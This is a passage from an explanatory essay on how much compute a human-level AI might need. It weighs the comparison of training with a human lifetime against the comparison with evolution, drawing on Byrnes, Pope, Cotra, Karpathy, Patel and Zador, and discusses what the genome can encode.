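He adds time for building the tools, which he guesses would take three to six years for a brain-like algorithm. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet, the image classifier that made it famous in 2012, to GPT-2, a language model with over a billion parameters, in 2019, but much of the resulting hardware and expertise would carry over. A commenter thought it might take even less time, having worked in a team of three that turned a rough paper on a new algorithm into an efficient program in less than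 a year.

### Whether the algorithm would suit existing chips

The price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar depends on the chips running something like deep learning. AI chips reach their speed by multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, which is most of what deep networks do. Byrnes assumes an algorithm fundamentally different from a deep network, so the same price may not apply.

In the exchange about electricity, Byrnes guessed that the thousandfold gap between the two energy figures came mostly from the difference between multiplying matrices and working on numbers fetched from arbitrary places in memory. If a brain-like algorithm needed mostly the second kind of operation, and each one cost a thousand times as much, the $10 million run would cost $10 billion. That would cancel the saving from dropping Cotra's factor of 1,000.

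A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a later post by Byrnes, raised a similar problem. Signals between neurons are sparse, meaning only a small fraction of synapses are active at any moment. The commenter argued that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, handle such circuits very differently from brains, so the number of spikes may be a poor guide to how long a chip will take to run them.

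Byrnes responds to this sort of worry by arguing that engineers who understand an algorithm can choose operations that suit the chip. His example in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* is sorting a list, which a neural network might learn to do through a long series of matrix multiplications but ordinary code would do far faster. He expects this advantage to be worth several orders of magnitude for a complete learning algorithm. A commenter expected much less, because a single well-chosen chip design could run almost any useful algorithm with well under a tenfold loss of efficiency. If the commenter is right, Byrnes loses one of his arguments for human design, but poor fit with the hardware would raise his $10 million figure by less than a factor of ten.

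Chips also have to exchange data. By one measure of how fast computers can follow links in a large network, the supercomputers of 2015 could not quite run a brain at its normal speed. Byrnes answers that most of the brain's connections are short. If 400 chips shared the work, each would cover a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres wide, and most signals would stay on one chip. He estimates that traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than the measure implies, but warns that this estimate is very rough.

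### Whether thirty years of experience must take thirty years

A person has one experience after another. If a brain-like model also had to process its training data in sequence and at human speed, training it would take decades, however cheap the compute was.

Byrnes's first answer is to run the model faster. AlphaStar's training used 10²³ FLOP in 14 days. At the same rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would take 140 days, and fitting thirty years of experience into that time would require running at about 80 times real speed. But AlphaStar learned from many games at once, and Byrnes notes that the comparison holds only if the new algorithm is as easy to divide among chips.

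A commenter thought the speed of a single copy hardly mattered, because a company would run many copies side by side. Byrnes turned this into a thought experiment. Engineers make ten copies of a model at the level of an eight-year-old, and each copy spends an hour on a different activity, such as reading a book about trucks, watching a programme about baking or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. Byrnes asked whether the engineers could then combine everything the copies learned into one model that is no worse than if it had done the ten activities in turn.

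He imagined that a machine-learning engineer would say yes, because networks routinely learn from large batches of examples, and that a biologist would say no, because brains did not evolve to do this. He had used the biologist's answer in the post as the worst case.

The commenter replied that animals are no evidence either way, because they can't copy and merge their brains and so would never have learned that way even if their learning algorithm allowed it. Learning from more examples at once also gives a more reliable estimate of how to adjust the weights. In one experiment, an image-recognition network that normally needed 117,000 training steps needed only 3,000 when each step used the whole dataset. With unlimited hardware, that would cut training time by a factor of 39.

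Byrnes accepted that parallel experience would help but doubted that it could replace all sequential learning. People learn multiplication before exponentiation, and both long before advanced algebra. Copies that studied very different subjects and merged often might shorten the thirty years, but he didn't know whether to fifteen years, five or two. Another commenter observed that brains learn quickly from one experience at a time, and that nobody knows how. If they do it by building each lesson on the one before, ten simultaneous lessons may teach less than ten in a row.

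This affects how long learning takes much more than how much compute it uses. Ten copies running for an hour use as much compute as one copy running for ten hours. Even if the copies couldn't be merged, running one model faster might shorten the time enough. Since chips are ten million times faster than neurons, engineers could be 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work and still run the model at 100 times human speed. Thirty years of learning would then take less than four months.

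The model would also need experience it could take in at that speed. If it had to spend tens of thousands of hours handling objects with a robot body and talking to people, faster chips would not help. Byrnes expects video, books and virtual environments to supply nearly everything, with a little practice in the real world at the end.

### Pope's comparison of brains and evolution

The AI researcher Quintin Pope also matches one human lifetime to one training run in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), but he starts from a different question. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve in many areas at once and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often point to human history, where evolution took millions of years to produce a brain that then transformed the world in a few thousand.

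Pope replies that no AI developer would copy evolution's balance between learning and selection. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, which he considers a conservative guess, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Natural selection makes one small change to the species in that time. The generation then dies, and in most species almost everything it learned is lost.

An AI company that worked like natural selection would train a model for a billion steps, delete it, make a small change to the code and start again. Real companies put most of their compute into one large run and keep the result. They tune the settings on much smaller models, so this outer loop uses far less compute than the final run. Pope therefore compares a step of gradient descent to an update in a brain, not to a generation of natural selection. He also treats people in the Stone Age and people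 today as separate training runs on different data, not as one trained system in two environments.

Human culture let each generation pass on part of what it had learned. Pope supposes that one ten-thousandth of that learning survives. Dividing 1.2 billion brain updates by 10,000 leaves about 120,000 per generation, so he concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. This estimate depends on two guesses, the surviving fraction and the assumption that a brain update is worth at least as much as a generation of selection. But his argument only requires culture to be much faster, and it would still be about 1,000 times faster if his estimate were a hundred times too high. AI training already keeps what it learns, so Pope doesn't expect a similar jump in AI.

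This weakens the evolution anchor, because nearly all of the 10⁴¹ FLOP in that estimate took place inside animals whose learning was lost, and engineers don't have to repeat that waste. Pope's argument gives much less support to the lifetime anchor. He says in a footnote that he doesn't find learning within a lifetime especially informative about AI, only far more informative than evolution, which he calls a very low bar. His comparison supports the claim that a lifetime and a training run play the same role, but it doesn't give a value for r.

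Critics objected to his account of culture. Other animals also teach their young, and their young imitate them, so some knowledge outlived individuals before humans existed. If passing on more knowledge was such an easy gain, it is odd that only one species made it. The critics suspect that something else changed, perhaps the arrival of symbolic language, which let people teach far more in the same lessons and think together in groups. A single invention of that kind could produce a sudden jump, and nobody knows whether AI will have a similar one.

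Pope answers that in other species the flow of knowledge between generations had reached its limit. Young chimpanzees get about the same head start from their elders in every generation, whereas the human stock of knowledge keeps growing. This describes the difference well enough but doesn't explain how humans got past the limit, so the critics are right that the cause is still unknown.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also objected that AI systems that help with AI research, or gather their own training data, would be doing roughly what culture did for people. Pope had already granted some similarity, but he expects a smaller jump because AI training has no billionfold waste to eliminate. In a comment on the response, Pope argued that brains are informative when evolution isn't, because brains and AI systems share working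 parts that do similar jobs, so a fact about one can carry over to the other. For example, people need far less data than GPT-4 was trained on, so learning systems that need far less data must be possible.

That is good evidence that a low r is possible, though not that engineers will achieve one soon. The lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP covers only one brain and leaves out the earlier brains that worked out language, mathematics and science. A child raised without any of these would not grow up to transform an economy. The omission is still reasonable, because engineers can give the model the same knowledge by training it on books.

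### Byrnes's view in 2025 and 2026

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues for much of what he had only assumed in 2021. He calls the cortex a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and is built from about 100 million repeating units. Humans invented farming, science and computers using the same brain design, without modification. He expects researchers to find the "simple(ish) core of intelligence" behind this, probably in 5 to 25 years, but doesn't expect large language models to reach it.

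His estimate of the compute has also fallen. He now guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level model from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Training it to adult level might take a couple of weeks. He also now lists merging what several copies have learned as one advantage such a model would have over people. In 2021 he had treated this as an open question.

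These numbers imply a very low r. PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or one four-hundredth of Cotra's figure for a lifetime. The card Byrnes has in mind performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so at full speed it would need nearly a year to perform 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Finishing in two weeks would take about 25 cards.

Byrnes defends these figures mostly in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He starts from Carlsmith's method and treats the brain's own computation as an upper limit, which he puts at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate. But at that speed, a brain would perform 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in only about ten months. To produce an adult mind with that much compute, engineers would need either a model that learns from far less experience than a person does or large savings of the kind in the sine-wave example.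 Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected human-level AI to need orders of magnitude more compute than Byrnes does.

One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* complained that its most controversial claims rest on Byrnes's intuition. Another, who had built models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, thought language models were more likely to be missing something like those deeper regions. If so, human-level AI might be a language model with some extra parts, and existing training runs would still be a useful guide to how much compute it would need.

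Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has found the algorithm despite decades of work and billions of dollars. He compares the search to trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem posed in 1859 that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. A proof can be hard to discover even if it looks simple in hindsight, and he thinks the same may be true of the brain's algorithm. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, though he lists a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. These exceptions make a long delay plausible, but they aren't evidence that AI is in one.

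In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (early 2026), Byrnes said he should not have predicted that language models would "plateau", and that he would probably have been surprised by how much they could already do. He still thinks they will always fall short of people in some ways. They train on tens of thousands of lifetimes of data, and he believes most of their ability comes from imitating it. He doubts that millions of them, left for thousands of years in a sealed virtual world with no new data, would build up science and technology as people did. He thinks that would take a system that keeps updating its weights as it learns.

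A commenter on the interview answered, much as Pope had about culture, that human knowledge has grown over the centuries because each generation trains the next, and that language models could do the same. A million copies of one model could each gather a week of experience, and their developer could use it all to train the next model. Byrnes replied that the models would also pass on their mistakes, and that each generation would become more confident in them. Another commenter thought that experiments and human review could catch the errors before they were passed on. That seems right for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work easily. In a field where the only way to test an idea is to try it for several years, mistakes would have much longer to spread.

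## The case that pretraining stands in for evolution

Byrnes and Pope treat pretraining as the counterpart of growing up. On a rival view, pretraining does for a language model roughly what evolution did for people, by turning a network with random weights into one that is ready to learn. The counterpart of a lifetime then comes after pretraining, when the model processes the text it is given or when engineers fine-tune it by training it further on particular tasks.

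### The two loops in GPT-3

Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 in this way, with pretraining as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner one. At the time, engineers usually adapted a language model to each new task by fine-tuning it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. A person often needs only a sentence of instructions or a couple of examples, and the team hoped that pretraining could give a model the same flexibility. Ordinary text contains many small repeated tasks, such as a column of sums or a list of words with their translations. A network that works out the pattern from the first few lines will predict the rest better, so gradient descent gradually trains the network to do this.

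To test this ability, the team put examples of a task into GPT-3's input. On quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset, the model got 64.3 percent right with only an instruction, 68 percent with one example and 71.2 percent with as many examples as would fit. On most tasks, larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones.

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its input or only recognises one from pretraining. The quiz results look more like recognition. One quiz question doesn't contain the answer to the next, so the examples could do little more than show GPT-3 what sort of answer to give, and the facts came from pretraining. But GPT-3 could use an unfamiliar word in a sentence after being given its definition once, which is harder to explain as memory.

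GPT-3's inner loop, the supposed counterpart of a human lifetime, was also very short. The model could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, and at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, reading them all took about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does that much in under a second. Newer models can take in far more text.

### Sutton's case for learning from experience

The comparison with evolution became prominent in autumn 2025, during an argument about whether language models are a good route to human-level AI. Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that improve with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that language-model researchers treat the essay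 almost as scripture and assume that their own models are a prime example of its argument.

Sutton disagreed in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, he objected that language models depend on a limited and biased stock of human writing. He would prefer a system that learns as animals do. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), such a system would learn by acting in the world, have built-in motives such as curiosity, and keep learning for as long as it was in use. It would have no separate training run, so a lifetime would be the natural unit for measuring its compute.

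### Karpathy's "crappy evolution"

Patel put Sutton's case to Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Sutton's case is that an animal is born with no language or labels and still makes sense of the world. Patel asked why an AI shouldn't do the same, instead of going through the equivalent of millions of years of training.

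Karpathy replied that animals don't start from scratch. A zebra runs after its mother a few minutes after it is born, far too soon to have learned by trial and reward, so evolution must have built the ability in. He thinks much of what looks like learning in young animals is really the brain maturing. In his view, people use reinforcement learning mainly for physical skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems. He would be delighted if a single algorithm could learn everything from experience, but he isn't sure one exists, and he is sure that animals don't work that way.

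Engineers don't know how to rerun evolution, but they can reach a useful starting point by pretraining a network to imitate documents from the internet. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because it is a practical substitute that gives the network enough built-in knowledge and ability for reinforcement learning to build on.

At OpenAI he had worked on a program without pretraining that was meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and it earned rewards too rarely to learn from them. Companies now train programs for this kind of work by starting from a language model. The earlier program's failure is good evidence that learning from rewards needs a prepared starting point. It doesn't settle whether pretraining corresponds to evolution or to childhood, since a person using a web page has benefited from both.

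Karpathy doesn't claim the match is exact. He says developers are building "ghosts" or spirits, not animals, because the models are entirely digital and come from imitating human writing. In *Animals vs Ghosts* he suggests that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. They start from a different place in the space of possible minds, though he thinks developers can and should make them somewhat more like animals over time. On this account neither evolution nor a human lifetime fits pretraining very well, because natural selection had no human writing to copy and no child reads trillions of words.

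### Whether evolution passes on knowledge

Patel objected that evolution and pretraining produce different things. Evolution has to pass everything on through about three gigabytes of DNA, which is too little to record the strength of every synapse, while a model's weights are in effect the finished brain. He concluded that evolution seems closer to finding the algorithm for learning within a lifetime, whereas pretraining stores the knowledge itself.

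*A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* makes the same objection by comparing proportions. It estimates that people acquire about 99.9 percent of what they know, measured by synapse strengths, from experience during their lives. In a language model the proportions are reversed, with an enormous amount of pretraining followed by a tiny amount of in-context learning.

Karpathy agreed that DNA can't contain the weights of a brain and must encode learning algorithms that take over after birth. But he answered that pretraining does two separate things: it teaches the network facts, and it develops internal circuits for recognising patterns and solving problems, including the ones behind in-context learning. He thinks the facts may even be a handicap, because models rely on them too much and do badly when a problem is unlike anything on the internet. He would like researchers to remove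 most of the facts and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

If Karpathy is right, evolution is a fair comparison for the part of pretraining that produces an ability to learn and a poor one for the part that stores facts, but nobody knows how to separate the two. Karpathy guesses that a cognitive core might need about a billion parameters, less than one percent of GPT-3's total. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, expects such a core to fail because he thinks knowledge is an essential part of thinking. He also argues that evolution supplies a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, in very few bits. The zebra example supports this, so Patel's contrast is a matter of degree.

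Patel and Karpathy also discussed whether the inner loop works differently from the outer one, as learning within a lifetime works differently from natural selection. Patel thought it did, since a model's weights don't change while it processes text. Karpathy was less sure, citing an experiment in which a network trained to continue a series of points on a line performed internal calculations that resembled gradient descent. He said other models may do something similar, but stressed that nobody really knows.

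The two loops at least differ greatly in how much they retain per token. Patel's example is Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. Its weights can store only about 0.07 bits per training token. When the trained model reads text, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of temporary data per token, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the temporary data to working memory. Both kinds of memory form within one person's lifetime, so his comparison leaves out evolution.

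### Measuring "the wrong loop"

How efficient models appear to be depends on whether a training run is compared with a human lifetime or with evolution as well. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), estimates that leading models train on close to a million times as much text as a person hears and reads by adulthood. One defence of the models is that evolution was humanity's pretraining, so it is unfair to start counting a person's data at birth. Patel responds by repeating his point about the size of the genome, and suggests that evolution supplied something closer to hyperparameters and a set of goals for learning.

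He also answers readers who accept the comparison with evolution. If pretraining does for a model what evolution did for people, a pretrained model should be able to learn a new skill with about as little instruction and practice as a person needs. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. Yet AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill they want a model to have, and the model may then attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times. This objection is better than the one about the genome because it doesn't depend on what DNA can hold.

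A 2026 reply, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, concedes that this training is "grotesque" but says that Patel is "measuring the wrong loop". Patel himself states the argument fairly in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*: a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations, so what matters in practice is how quickly the model learns within each conversation, and that has been improving.

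*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) points out that a leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the manual once. It argues that people, too, learn quickly because of what they bring to a task. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues altered a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and monsters by sight. When they hid all the main visual cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20.

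This result doesn't favour evolution over childhood as the source of the advantage, because people learn that keys open doors after they are born. The same post describes learning to drive as fine-tuning after a "pretraining run" of about two decades, which makes growing up part of pretraining. A pretrained model would then stand in for both evolution and childhood, and only an adult's learning of a new skill would correspond to what the model learns afterwards.

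Byrnes objected in the comments that even this comparison leaves a gap. He said no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. If one could, he argued, somebody would have used it instead of the methods self-driving car companies have used. The post's author agreed that some ideas are still missing but thought the limited computers inside cars were a large part of the explanation.

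The "wrong loop" reply is persuasive about whether training is worth the large amount of compute it uses. It doesn't reduce that amount, and a forecaster estimating the compute needed for the first human-level model still has to count the outer loop. Inner-loop learning also doesn't persist the way learning within a human lifetime does. Whatever a model works out during a conversation is lost at the end unless someone trains it back into the weights, which again requires the large amounts of data that gradient descent needs.

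### Where the figure of 10⁴¹ comes from

If pretraining stands in for evolution, it might seem to need as much compute as evolution used. The usual estimate of that compute is Cotra's evolution anchor, which multiplies a length of time by a rate of computation.

The time runs from the first animals with neurons, about 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶. For the rate, she needed the combined computation of all the brains alive at a typical moment, and she based it on nematodes, tiny worms that exist in vast numbers. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive today. Taking the middle of that range and assuming that each worm's nervous system performs 10,000 FLOP/s gives:

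10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

The world's 7 billion people come to about the same, at 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, but for nearly all of history there were few people or none. Cotra therefore assumed that the average animal was about as simple as a nematode and that about 10²¹ were alive at any time. So:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The uncertainty in the number of worms alone could move the total to 10⁴⁰ or 10⁴².

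In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) made an earlier estimate by counting neurons instead of animals. They assume 10¹⁹ insects with about 10⁵ neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, so simulating all of them for a billion years would take about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, thousands of times Cotra's figure. A realistic electrical model of each neuron would multiply this total by 1,000, while modeling neurons in groups might divide it by 100 to 1,000. Cotra's figure is a little below the bottom of this range.

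### The missing environment and other objections

Both estimates count only the computation inside nervous systems. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that neurons fire in response to the world around them, so rerunning evolution would also require simulating that world. Similarly, a program that plays the board game Go needs a board as well as a network.

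The compute needed to simulate the world depends on how detailed it has to be. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Running one such world for the whole of evolutionary history would add about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10⁴¹. At the other extreme, Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists an estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule.

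One reader of Sempere's argument allotted the environment an intermediate amount of compute, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, which is less than half of what the worms' nervous systems use. That would provide about 10¹² FLOP/s for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface, roughly the speed of a good graphics card. But each worm would get only about 4,000 FLOP/s, so the total would rise steeply if every worm needed its own detailed surroundings.

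Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is a close copy of nature. Engineers could design one that tests reasoning directly, and it might take much less compute to run. In any case, the objection is about rerunning evolution and barely applies to pretraining, because the environment there is a collection of text, which takes almost no compute to supply.

Another objection is that evolution may have produced intelligence on Earth by luck. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it fails to on nearly all others, so one success is weak evidence of how much computation evolution usually needs. Ahuja and Schmidt list an estimate that accounting for this could raise the computation required by up to six orders of magnitude.

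Their own calculation, however, gives a slightly lower figure than Cotra's. They convert the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into computation at the efficiency of a human body, which gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. But the Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and at the efficiency of a 20-watt brain performing Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 10¹⁶ seconds of sunlight would be enough for about 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Their limit must therefore exclude nearly all the sunlight or assume a far slower brain than Carlsmith's, so it is not a strong reason to revise Cotra's figure.

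### Why pretraining need not cost as much as evolution

The evolution anchor assumes that engineers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection. There are good reasons to reject that assumption, even for someone who agrees with Karpathy that pretraining stands in for evolution.

Natural selection gets very little information from each life. The number of offspring an animal leaves doesn't show which of its genes helped or how to improve them. The next mutations are random, whereas gradient descent makes every adjustment to reduce the error.

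Knowing which way to change each weight can save a search an enormous amount of compute. Suppose an engineer tried to improve GPT-3 by changing one weight at a time and checking whether its predictions got better. Testing every weight once would take 175 billion forward passes through the network. One forward pass and one backward pass give the same information for all the weights, and together they take about as much compute as three forward passes. Testing the weights one at a time therefore takes nearly 60 billion times as much compute. This ratio doesn't measure how inefficient evolution was, because natural selection is faster than testing one change at a time. A population tries many mutations at once, and sexual reproduction combines them.

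An engineer could also skip much of what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom mention the contest between parasites and immune systems, mutations that kill their carriers every time they recur, and environments so deadly that few animals lived long enough to benefit from learning. A larger brain also uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often worked against intelligence. They say that avoiding such waste could reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to choose between these numbers. These reductions would lower Cotra's figure to 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ FLOP, the last of which is about ten seconds of one brain's activity.

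Pretraining also has an advantage in its data, because a language model imitates text written by people with evolved brains and thousands of years of culture to draw on. Natural selection had to produce those brains without any examples to copy. GPT-3 acquired some ability to learn from its input after 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training, about 300,000 trillion times less than the evolution anchor. An outer loop can therefore produce a useful inner one with far less than 10⁴¹ FLOP, though GPT-3's ability was too far below a person's to show how much compute a human-level model would need.

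Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, classes deep learning as a form of lifetime learning and compares evolution to researchers' slow development of network designs and training methods. But he still thinks that evolution did most of the computation behind human intelligence, and he wants researchers to put more computing power into automated evolutionary search. His main evidence is that evolution took about a billion times as long as a childhood. He concedes that the computation in evolution may be "dumb" and the computation in a lifetime "smart", and the amount of smart computation needed to replace the dumb kind can't be worked out from the ratio of times.

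## What the genome supplies and how to count the cost of finding it

People who compare training with biology disagree about how much the genome gives a newborn. Byrnes likens the genome to an engineer's source code, and Patel likens it to hyperparameters plus a set of goals. Karpathy thinks it gives animals abilities that a model has to get from pretraining. If the genome holds little more than settings, engineers can write the equivalent themselves, and counting a person's compute from birth makes sense. If it holds a lot of useful knowledge, a model has to get it some other way, and training may take more compute than a lifetime does.

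### How much a genome can hold

The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion chemical letters. There are four possible letters, so each one stores two bits, and the whole sequence stores about 750 megabytes. Using a full byte for each letter would give the three gigabytes that Patel mentions. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares the genome's capacity to about an hour of streaming video.

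Zador also works out how much information it would take to list every connection in a brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in all. Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes 37 bits, so:

10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That figure is about 600,000 times what the genome can store, even if every letter described the brain, and it doesn't include the strength of each connection.

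A genome can be large enough to specify the wiring of a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A full table of which neurons connect to which takes about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome stores about 200 million. The worm's wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. The human genome is about 30 times as long as the worm's, but a human brain has about 300 million times as many neurons.

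So nobody can inherit an adult's knowledge synapse by synapse, but the genome could still supply more than a list of hyperparameters. The settings that distinguish the eight versions of GPT-3 fit in a small table, whereas even 1 percent of the genome is 7.5 megabytes, as much text as several long novels.

Short rules can also describe very large structures. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to specify the wiring of a grid of any size. Real neurons often recognise their partners by marker molecules on the cell surface, so a rule about two markers can cover millions of connections. *The Genomic Code* (2024) describes the genome as a compressed model of the organism, built by natural selection over many generations and decoded by each embryo as it grows.

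Zador also gives the example of an instruction to take the rules of Go and find the network that plays as well as possible. That one sentence specifies an expert player, but finding the player takes an enormous amount of computation. The length of a description in bytes is therefore a poor guide to how much compute it takes to produce the description or carry it out.

Genome size is also a poor guide to ability. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as a person's. Zador suggests that because our genome could have been much larger, its small size may be an advantage, by favouring general rules over fine detail. The lungfish is evidence that a much larger genome is possible, but not that a small one is an advantage.

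### What newborn animals can do

A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they are born. Newly hatched turtles head for the sea, according to *Complex computation from developmental priors*. These animals have had little time to learn, but the best evidence that behavior can be inherited comes from cases where researchers have separated inheritance from experience, two of which Zador cites. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and when a mother of one species raises pups of the other, the pups still dig the way their biological parents do. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces to other things the first time they see one.

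The genome often supplies a framework for learning. When young rats leave the nest for the first time, certain cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, immediately begin to form a map of the new space. The rats inherit the ability to make maps, but each map depends on where they go. Similarly, a monkey has to learn which face belongs to which monkey.

Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. He argues that natural selection favours inherited behaviour. If one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth, and a rival starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive to breed. Learning helps when the environment changes too quickly for inherited behaviour to keep up. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn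 where the local ones are.

Zador's argument is persuasive for insects and other short-lived animals but, as he points out, people spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. An AI that could transform the economy would need language, science and programming much more than skills like digging burrows. Nobody inherits a particular language, and researchers still argue about how much of the ability to learn one is innate.

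Zador treats a training run as corresponding partly to evolution and partly to lifetime learning. A network that starts with random weights has to acquire both what an animal inherits and what it learns, so he says it would be about as accurate to call its training "supervised evolution" as supervised learning. On this view, a lifetime's compute omits some of what training must accomplish, but how much it omits depends on how much of the inheritance engineers can write in by hand.

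### Inherited rewards

Byrnes thinks the most important part of what the genome supplies is a set of rewards. Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk article on this theory, has argued since 2016 that natural selection gave the brain many specialised training signals. An animal can't learn from whether it survives and reproduces, because that outcome comes too late to be useful, so the brain rewards intermediate steps such as eating, keeping warm, playing and exploring.

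These rewards differ between species and can lead similar brains to learn very different things. Marblestone suggests that beavers may find picking up sticks rewarding, while human infants pay special attention to faces and voices. The superior colliculus, a separate visual system in the midbrain, detects faces, movement and threats before the cortex has learned to recognise anything. If Byrnes is right, the monkeys' preference for faces could come from this system, and the cortex could still start out knowing almost nothing.

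A small inherited signal can lead to a lot of learning. In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a computer model of how infants learn about hands and eyes. It starts with a simple detector for events in which one object sets another in motion. The object causing the motion is usually a hand, so the detector provides labelled examples from which the model learns what hands look like, without being given a description of one. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so the model can then learn to tell where someone is looking.

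Songbirds provide evidence from real brains. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises it thousands of times, while neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, signal whether each note is closer to the memory or further from it. The bird can inherit a drive to match whatever song it memorises, though not the particular adult's song itself. Its brain suppresses the error signals when it sings to a mate.

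Byrnes also has to explain how a fixed set of rewards can respond to situations that were absent during human evolution, such as embarrassing oneself in front of an admired scientist. He proposes that the brain contains perhaps hundreds or thousands of circuits that learn to predict the inherited reactions. A circuit that predicts laughter, for example, might respond to tickling at first and gradually come to respond to jokes. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different parts of a learning centre, which fits the general idea, but the detailed version for people is still mostly hypothesis.

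If the genome mainly supplies rewards, they need not add much compute to a training run, because a reward can take only a few lines of code. Finding out which rewards to write may be much harder. Engineers may have to train a model for a long time to learn whether a set of rewards works well, so several wrong attempts could mean several long runs. Byrnes's estimate that one or two full runs might be enough therefore assumes that most mistakes show up in small experiments.

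### Networks built from a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small set of rules can produce a network that works without any training. They used a large network to do the task and a small one to act as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces all the weights of the large network.

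To find a good genome, the team trained the large network briefly, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could. They started the next round from the small network's output and repeated the process hundreds of times. The small network was too small to store every weight, so it had to capture patterns in them.

The table gives results for two image tasks. Compression is the number of parameters in the large network divided by the number in its genome. A network with random weights scores about 10 percent on both tasks.

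| Task | Compression | Score before any training | Score of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting colour photographs into ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

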